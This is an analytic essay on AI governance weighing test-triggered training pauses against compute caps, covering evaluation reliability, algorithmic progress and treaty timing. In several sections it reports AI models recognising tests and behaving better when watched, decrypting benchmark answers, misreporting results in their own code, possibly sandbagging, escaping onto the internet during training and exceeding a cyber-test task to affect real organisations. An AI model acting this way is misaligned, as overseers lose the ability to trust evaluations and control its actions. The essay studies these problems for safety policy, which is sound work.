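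Still, these cases can't show how often tests miss a danger. A test that correctly finds a model safe doesn't cause a halt and gets little news coverage, and an undetected failure leaves no record. Five of the seven stoppages were at OpenAI, which could mean that it had weaker controls than other companies, responded to problems more readily, or disclosed more of them.

We have even less evidence about how an unconditional moratorium would work, because no government has tried one for frontier training. With the June order, Washington made an American company withdraw a model for 19 days, but that doesn't show whether it could keep a training ban in place for years or whether China would agree to do the same.

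## What if the tests miss the danger?

A conditional pause protects people only from dangers that somebody detects in time. Testers might not draw out a model's full ability, or the model might recognise the test and behave differently. Testers might also look for the wrong danger. Even a good test comes too late if the harm happens during training or early internal use, or if a model's abilities jump between tests.

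### Tests that can't find the limit

In 2023 Hubinger wrote that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make tests of dangerous abilities reliable. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum strongly disagreed, arguing that people often find new ways to get more out of a model and nobody can predict when. A model connected to tools and other software may also do far more than it can alone, so testers have to anticipate what all its later users might come up with.

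Hubinger conceded that the original claim was probably too strong, but thought the problem was manageable because new techniques seemed to improve models much less than making them larger did. For example, asking a model to reason step by step didn't help much on most tasks. That example is much less convincing now that developers have trained models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a clear acceleration on several measures to the release of these reasoning models in 2024. Hubinger's other suggestion, which holds up better, was that developers could test for the skills that would make new techniques work, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors, and restrict the model's release once it had them.

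Testers can also run out of hard enough tasks. In June, METR (2026) tried to set a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

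METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a policy had required a pause at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached that threshold.

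METR has since added longer tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' time horizons had reached up to 27 hours and were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also say in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, and for the longest tasks it often has only a guess.

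That uncertainty matters more for a pause than for a forecast. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated the human times, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about four months of progress at the current pace, so a pause triggered by a time horizon could start four months early or late.

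The tests may also overstate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If Naam is right, a trigger based on time horizons would start a pause too soon, at least for dangers that require long, messy projects. The comparison is less reassuring about hacking, because the tests for it are much closer to real hacking.

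Judgement is harder still to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. That is a problem for any policy that would pause training when AI can choose good research directions for itself.

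### What a model could do and what it would do

*RSPs are pauses done right* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model could do if it were trying, from safety evaluations, which test what it would actually try to do. A safety evaluation might check whether a model would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger admitted that nobody could yet do safety evaluations reliably.

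Hubinger could accept this gap in 2023 because a model that is too weak to take over can't do so, whatever its goals. Developers could therefore rely mainly on capability evaluations at first, while researchers developed better safety evaluations. But capability evaluations are meant to show what a model could do "if it were trying". A model that deliberately did badly could get a reassuring score, and testers would need to know something about its intentions to rule this out. Fine-tuning helps because it trains the model directly to succeed at the task.

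Models can already recognise some tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6, asked to find obscure information on the web, instead worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. This cheating raises the score, so it wouldn't hide a dangerous ability, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

A model that behaves better because it knows it is being watched is more worrying for safety evaluations. In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour.

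| Model | Took the shortcut, no warning | Took the shortcut, told it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 had cheated so rarely on a wider set of tasks that the author at first took the flagged runs for mistakes by the automated grader. The author then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

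Anthropic has looked for the same problem inside its models. It uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model then scores whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantial choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model might be more careful during a test, or bolder because it thinks nothing is real. Without knowing which, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous.

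Oversight outside tests is getting harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Hubinger's admission therefore still holds, although companies now run safety evaluations and act on them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra largely because of such tests. Tests can provide good evidence that a model is dangerous, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is safe, and becomes weaker still as models get better at recognising tests. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can keep ruling out sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing".

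These experiments show that some models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which is part of what a model would need to hide a dangerous ability. None of the experiments found a model hiding one. Such a model would be the worst case for a conditional pause, because the pause would never begin.

### Harm that comes before a result

A test can do harm before it produces a result. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

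Those are normally signs of a good test, since a real attacker would have internet access and would try to get past the safeguards. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, with live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and a review of how it designs tests. These changes seem sensible, but the more testers restrict a model, the less they learn about what it could do without restrictions.

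Other harms come even earlier. OpenAI's model escaped onto the internet in September during a training exercise, and staff were already using the company's long-running model when they discovered its failures. A test required only before public release would have come too late for both. Companies can test a model before their own staff use it, as OpenAI now does for alignment. But nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, so companies have to manage some of the risk from training through containment.

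### Jumps between tests

Cotra's figures seem to show a sudden jump in time horizons, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that much of the jump could be noise. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months later, had one of about 12. On METR's November trend, the horizon would have reached only about eight hours in that time.

In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered this much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which is fairly close to the original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Progress on this measure seems to have been very fast but not especially jumpy.

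Individual models can still arrive in quick succession. On 23 September, about three weeks after Anthropic published its safety assessment of Fable 5.1, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above that model on tasks with checkable answers. METR caught this step because it evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release. A policy that tested only at fixed intervals of several months could have missed it.

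A steady average can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of an attack right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the attack in about 60%. A tester who tracked the individual steps would see the danger coming, but one who ran only the complete attack might find that a weak model had become dangerous between two tests.

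### Dangers nobody tests for

Anthropic's policy has a known gap of this kind. Its automated-research threshold covers several fields in which very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and probably closer to its models' strengths. It also expects automated AI research to lead to the other dangers very quickly. The choice is defensible, but a model that is unusually good at weapons research might not trigger this threshold.

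Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. In the online discussion of Hubinger's proposal, one critic argued that, besides testing for every problem anyone has imagined, a developer should have strong evidence that there are no catastrophic problems it failed to imagine, and should pause until it can estimate that risk. Hubinger agreed that this was the right worry and proposed requiring developers to understand a model well enough to notice a problem that their other tests had missed.

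As of December 2026, no developer can meet that standard for a frontier model, so anyone who takes the critic's rule literally should want training to stop now.

### How much is a passed test worth?

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones would miss 40 dangerous models and flag 80 safe ones.

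The test misses 40 dangerous models and passes 720 safe ones, so 40 of the 760 models that pass, or about 5%, are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, it misses 120 of them, and about 14% of the 840 models that pass are dangerous. Because 20% of all the models were dangerous before testing, a pass on the weaker test is only slightly reassuring.

If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous before testing, *c* the share of dangerous models the test catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then the chance that a passing model is dangerous is

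*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The same test also becomes less reassuring as models get stronger, because more of them are dangerous to begin with:

| Dangerous before testing | Still dangerous after passing, if the test catches 80% | Still dangerous after passing, if it catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 18% | 40% |

Running the test again may not help. If two tests each caught 40% of dangerous models and their errors were unrelated, about 10% of the models that passed both would be dangerous. But suppose the first test missed 120 dangerous models because the testers didn't know a certain prompting technique. If they repeat the test without that technique, they will miss the same 120, and about 14% of the models that pass will still be dangerous. A second test helps much more if it uses different methods and evidence.

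Outside evaluators don't always provide an independent check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from automated AI research as low and said METR's findings were consistent with this. But METR (2026) had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own, with access to the model for ten business days. METR's agreement is still some evidence, but if Anthropic's information was misleading, both assessments could be wrong for the same reason.

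Nobody knows the miss rate of any test for catastrophic danger. To measure it, researchers would need models that they already knew to be dangerous. Some researchers, including Hubinger, deliberately train models with harmful tendencies to study them. Such models could show whether a test catches a planted problem, but a problem that arises by accident may look quite different.

### Campos's objection from risk management

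Siméon Campos, who had worked on AI standards for European and international bodies, argued in 2023 that companies were skipping the most important parts of ordinary risk management. He said the operator of a dangerous facility should start by deciding how much risk is acceptable. His example was the American rule that a reactor design must have a theoretical chance of core damage of at most one in 10,000 per year. The operator then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each failure would be, and adds protections until the risk is below the limit. Monitoring comes afterwards, to check that the assessment still holds and missed nothing major.

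Campos thought tests of AI models belonged mainly in that last stage. Scaling policies instead began with a dangerous ability and a test for it, without stating how likely a catastrophe would be if a model had the ability. A policy might be triggered, for example, when most people with a life sciences degree could use a model to make a bioweapon. Campos argued that without a stated limit on risk, nobody can say whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of them could.

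Campos also objected that the policies had no thorough process for finding dangers, including those that arise when several abilities interact. Nuclear accidents have often surprised the people running the plant, and engineers at Chernobyl hadn't thought their accident was possible. Campos wrote that in risk management, not knowing counts as a failure. But if a pause takes effect only after a positive test, developers who don't know whether a model is dangerous may continue training it.

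This last criticism seems right, at least for policies like Anthropic's first one. The demand for numbers is harder to satisfy, because developers don't understand their models nearly as well as engineers understand reactors. Campos had asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that a model at Anthropic's level 3 would cause human extinction, and their answers ranged from several percent to 5%. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and no such catastrophe has happened. But even if the risk were 5% a year, humanity would have about a 92% chance of surviving those 19 months, so its survival is only weak evidence against the estimate.

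Campos replied that the nuclear industry had been equally ignorant in the 1970s and learned to estimate risks by practising. That is a fair answer for an industry with decades to practise, but it is less convincing for AI, which changes every few months. Even so, a rough estimate would let outsiders see how much risk a company is willing to accept.

Anthropic has since moved closer to Campos's approach by requiring an argued case and an estimate of overall risk. But its September system card describes the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low rather than very low", after the incidents in cyber tests. An outsider can't tell from those words whether Anthropic means one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

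### Do dangerous abilities rise together?

Hubinger argued that measuring any one dangerous ability should be enough, because most of them should be highly correlated. Companies could then focus on testing the abilities that policymakers found most convincing. They could also check whether the abilities did rise together, and change their approach if not.

Better models are usually better at most things, but a model's abilities can still differ enough between areas to matter. Anthropic said in September that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released, and that it could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and that it was still well below the level of the company's own researchers.

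These differences partly reflect how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

When abilities develop at different times, a pause can start too early as well as too late. If coding improves before research judgement, a coding test will give an early warning about automated research. But if a company relies on a test of research judgement to warn about hacking too, the warning may come after the model can already hack well. Testing a single ability is therefore safe only if that ability is among the first to develop, and a company has to measure several to find out which develop first. The main companies now set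 separate thresholds for different dangers, which is roughly the change Hubinger allowed for.

Correlation is even less helpful with a danger that nobody has identified. Even if some unknown ability rises in step with coding, a tester wouldn't know which coding score to worry about. And if a model recognises tests in general, or the testers lack an important technique, all the scores could be misleading.

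### Would a low trigger solve the problem?

Shah argued that a regulator could make the risk of pausing too late tiny by choosing a trigger that models would reach well before they became dangerous. Shah suggested pausing once an AI agent passed ten or more of the tasks in ARC Evals' test for self-replication.

In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold lets the test catch 98% of dangerous models but also makes it flag half of the safe ones. The test now passes only four dangerous models and 400 safe ones, so a model that passes is dangerous about 1% of the time, which is a big improvement. But it also stops 596 of the 1,000 models, and about two-thirds of those are safe. Developers would see mostly unnecessary pauses and would press for a higher threshold.

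Anthropic's 2023 policy set a low trigger, requiring stronger safeguards when a model showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. In October 2024 the company demoted this threshold to a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically require them. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for level 3 safeguards.

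Anthropic may well have been right. But a low trigger is supposed to go off before a model is dangerous, so there will usually be a good argument that models approaching it are still safe. If the company accepts that argument each time, it loses the safety margin that made the trigger useful. The incentive to report a pass makes the company more likely to accept it.

Shah was proposing a regulation, which a company couldn't have downgraded on its own. A government would hear the same arguments from industry, but it would probably have to change the rule more slowly and in public. Shah acknowledged that an unconditional pause would be harder to game because it has fewer parts to manipulate, which might matter a lot in the long run. In the short term, Shah expected the leading companies to behave because they cared at least somewhat about safety.

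A low trigger leaves room for error, so it works best when testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities or when capabilities jump suddenly. It helps much less if the test doesn't cover the danger or the model deliberately does badly. It can also turn a conditional pause into something close to a moratorium. Public models can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than three working days, so they would probably pass ten of the 2023 replication tasks. If governments had adopted Shah's example and left it unchanged, developers would probably already have had to pause, and could have continued only by showing that the risks would not arise.

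## What would a ban on large training runs miss?

A ban on large training runs can stop a dangerous model that would have passed every test, because the ban doesn't depend on drawing out the model's full ability or working out its goals. But the ban needs a line between permitted and forbidden training, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from models below any fixed line.

### Why the line is usually training compute

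Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rejected dangerous capability tests as the trigger for a global pause because such tests can't cover failures that nobody has thought of. The group, which includes PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, instead chose training compute, a single number that officials can apply before a dangerous ability appears. Memory speed and the links between chips also affect how much a cluster can train, but the group thought these too complicated for a clear trigger.

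Compute is a reasonable guide to general ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined models after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training (pretraining), and found that the best performance developers achieved rose consistently with pretraining compute. But when it separated ability into several dimensions, only the main one rose clearly with compute. A compute cap may therefore do less to limit a narrow dangerous skill than to limit general ability.

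Compute is a weaker guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers support compute thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. A moratorium can allow for this uncertainty by setting a low compute threshold, but it then bans many harmless models.

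For models above the line, a cap works whatever the danger, including harm during training such as OpenAI's escape in September. It is also harder to game, as Shah acknowledged. A developer can't choose an easy test, and a model can't behave well only while being tested. The developer could still misreport its compute or split one large run into several small ones, but an inspector would at least be checking a quantity that everyone defines the same way.

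The best argument for a cap may be that trained models are hard to control. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. (Peter Barnett co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. A cap that prevents the training avoids these problems, which a conditional pause would face if it began after a dangerous model existed.

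### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 27 times as much compute with the original methods, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the 10²⁵ line in PauseAI's treaty, although nobody has broken the cap.

To hold effective compute constant, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year. The cap would fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Each cut is 0.48 orders of magnitude, close to the 0.5 that Shah assumed in 2023.

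The threefold annual rate is a historical average for pretraining, and newer estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute behind the treaty, found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023–2025 and projected about 20-fold over the following year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size are held fixed.

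| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap permits after three years | Yearly cut needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 4 times as much effective compute | 38% |
| 3-fold (historical average) | 27 times | 67% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1,000 times | 90% |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 8,000 times | 95% |

The high estimates measure how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with models trained with more. That is the right measure for the first years of a moratorium, since today's best models are well ahead of what a 10²⁴ FLOP run can produce. It may be a poor guide to how quickly developers could surpass today's best models without larger runs.

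*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes closer to answering that second question by comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. Ability among these models rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the study's scale, with a median of about 0.4. So ability rises even without more compute, but the range is too wide for a regulator to set next year's cap precisely.

### Would the cap slow the algorithms too?

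A fixed cap would permit much less than the table suggests if efficiency gains depend on training ever larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The techniques they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain.

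They then trained models of several sizes and found that switching from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency more at larger scale. The Transformer was about eight times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level. Together with a better balance between model size and data, this switch accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If they are right, much of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas came from using a few ideas with more computing power, and a cap would stop that part of the progress.

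The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to 10²³ FLOP. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress. Models improved considerably in the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 review without much growth in training compute.

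A cap also wouldn't stop people from inventing new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation. The study doesn't count failed experiments or later large-scale checks, so the true requirements may be higher. But researchers under a cap would try to use less compute, and might concentrate on methods that make small runs more powerful.

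These two studies are compatible. Researchers can invent many methods with little compute, but some methods may help only in large runs. A cap would then slow progress without stopping it, and the yearly gain might be closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

### Other ways to improve a model below the line

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the yearly gain at the frontier at more than 30-fold, close to the 35-fold implied by Anthropic's 2024 estimates. Raw training compute contributed about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms and post-training contributed the rest. If the total is 30-fold, freezing raw compute would remove 2.2 of the 4.9 doublings each year. That would leave a nearly sevenfold yearly gain, provided the sources of gain are independent.

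Post-training can make up for a smaller initial run. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Training models to reason at length made them roughly ten times more efficient on some science and mathematics tests, equivalent to about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A well-drafted cap would count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it couldn't cancel the efficiency gain. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so a developer could also add a dangerous speciality to a permitted model with little additional compute.

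Using more compute when a model runs can have a similar effect. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed existing legal thresholds for training compute and found that none imposes obligations on running a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude more training compute can reduce the compute needed for each run by about one order of magnitude. If the same tradeoff holds in reverse, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could make up the difference by using three to ten times as much compute on each answer. The extra compute would be expensive for a popular chatbot but would cost little for someone who needs a single weapon design.

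In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers usually count only the small model's compute, so the small model could fall below a cap that its teacher far exceeded. The small model mostly copies what its teacher can already do, so if a moratorium began now, distillation could bring new models close to the level of the best models of 2026, but they would need other methods to go further.

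Use of existing models would also keep growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. More copies of a model can attempt more cyberattacks or do more research, even if each copy is no more capable than before.

Scher and colleagues' treaty lets people keep using existing models. Barnett defended this in August, arguing that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop directly harmful models. In November, METR found that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which makes his assumption doubtful. If existing models already meet his definition, governments would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, even on small clusters.

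### What the repairs would cost

Lowering the cap is the simplest fix. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in two years at the tenfold rate. Eight H100s running at half speed can do 10²² FLOP in about a month. A server with eight of these chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, and many university groups and small companies own such equipment. A cap of 10²² FLOP would forbid them from running month-long jobs on it.

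Somebody would also have to decide how fast to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly and lowers the cap when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. This reintroduces tests, though general ability is easier to test than danger. The panel could react only after somebody had trained the more efficient model, and progress may come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

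Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and approved training runs could use only methods on a permitted list. These restrictions would reduce scientific freedom and prevent some useful discoveries, since the same algorithm may make both dangerous models and medical models more efficient. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would also work badly once AI systems could do the research themselves, because monitoring human researchers would no longer be enough.

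The third repair is to limit chips. The treaty forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. But 16 H100s running at half speed for a year could do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, then within about 15 months a year-long run on such a cluster could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run using today's methods. Governments would have to lower this limit too, and eventually it would cover home computers.

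Chips could instead count their own operations and stop when a licence ran out. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a software version might be ready within a year, though a skilled owner could tamper with it. Sealed hardware would be safer but needs several years of research. Either would give whoever issues the licences great power over ordinary computing, and developers might still split a large run across many chips, each within its licensed allowance.

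### What gets past a cap, and what gets past a test

The table assumes a fixed cap with none of these repairs, and a test-based trigger that every developer obeys.

| Source of danger | Fixed cap on training | Test-based trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown danger in a model from a larger run | Stopped | Missed |
| Larger model that hides its abilities | Stopped | Probably missed |
| Harm during a larger training run | Stopped | Missed, unless an earlier test triggered |
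| Known danger in a small, efficient model | Missed | Caught, if the test works |
| Existing model with better tools or more time to reason | Missed | Caught, if somebody tests it again |
| Many more copies of a model already in use | Missed | Missed, if the test examines only one copy |

A cap on the largest training runs misses more each year as methods improve, but outsiders can see much of this in published benchmark scores and prices. When tests miss a danger, there may be no sign that they did. Governments could cap the largest runs and also test smaller models and new uses of old ones. This combination would still miss a small model with a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

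## Is it better to stop now or to wait for evidence of danger?

A government that combines caps with tests must still decide when to stop training. In 2023 Shah and others wanted to wait until a test showed danger, because they expected a later pause to be more useful and easier to achieve. Their opponents thought it might be too late to arrange a pause by then.

### The case for waiting

Safety researchers can learn more from stronger models. Shah expected the extra time with such models to greatly help many kinds of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Waiting would also let people see how powerful models cause harm in practice, instead of guessing.

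Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, treated the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a test of what a pause would do. Safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. Belrose thought this achieved very little and left the field with several misleading ideas. She expected a pause at the level of GPT-4 to bring a similar period of little progress, because developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well.

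That history is an imperfect guide to a pause today, because researchers would still have the existing models. In 2019 they had almost nothing to study, but they now have models that recognise tests and break into other companies' systems. They are unlikely to run out of problems to study soon, though stronger models may have different ones.

Shah's other main reason was political. As models improve, the danger becomes easier to see, so more people should be willing to accept a long pause. If campaigners could have won a six-month pause in 2023 but could win a five-year pause in 2027, waiting would give researchers more time as well as better models. In November 2026, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still thought it was too early to pause. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) includes the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand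 what's at stake."

Patel had raised a different objection in September, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and cited Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied that pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Developers could use the pause to make sure the systems about to start the explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

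Some people now favor pausing before there is evidence of danger, so that companies can improve their security first. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Much of that security work doesn't require a stronger model. Anthropic gave similar reasons for delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Such reasons can justify a pause of months more easily than one of decades.

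Patel and Sanders may also be closer on timing than they sounded. By November Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, as he explained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). If he is right, he could come to support a pause in only a year or two.

### The case for stopping now

David Manheim wanted governments to begin preparing in 2023 for a pause that would start about two years later, because laws and treaties take a long time. Even if a legislature passed a bill at once, the law might not take effect for months or years. Two countries negotiating a narrow nuclear treaty need years to start talking and another three or four to agree, and climate treaties can take more than a decade.

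The problem gets worse if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a treaty takes three years to negotiate and talks begin only when a test triggers them. At the normal pace of progress, the test has to trigger talks while models are still three years short of danger. If progress doubles in speed, it has to do so while they are still six years short, measured at the normal pace. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said on Patel's podcast that developers were slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. If they do, a treaty process that waits for a trigger has almost no chance of finishing in time.

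But this is an argument for negotiating now, which governments could do without halting any training. They could sign a treaty whose limits took effect only once a test triggered them. Manheim told Shah that a conditional version of his pause would be fine. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes a strong case for having at least the option to stop if the evidence gets worse. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes".

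Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that anyone should rely on being able to pause when they haven't tried it. Developers may know exactly where the danger begins and still stop too late, because stopping takes longer than they expected. Westover also thinks that companies' promises to stop in the future are hard to believe, and that a company shows it is serious by accepting the losses from stopping now. Nobody knows when a test will trigger a pause, so it may take governments by surprise.

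In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, showing China that the United States is serious, and trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. This plan would risk the American lead, which Westover puts at several months. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder. The United States would be in that position if the talks failed after using up most of its lead.

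Some advocates of a pause worry that AI development could pass a point of no return before anyone recognises it. AI systems might improve one another so fast that people remained in charge only in name, relying on simplified explanations of research they no longer understood. Or a country might depend on AI so heavily for its economy or defence that switching it off seemed worse than leaving it on. In either situation, even an accurate test could detect the danger too late.

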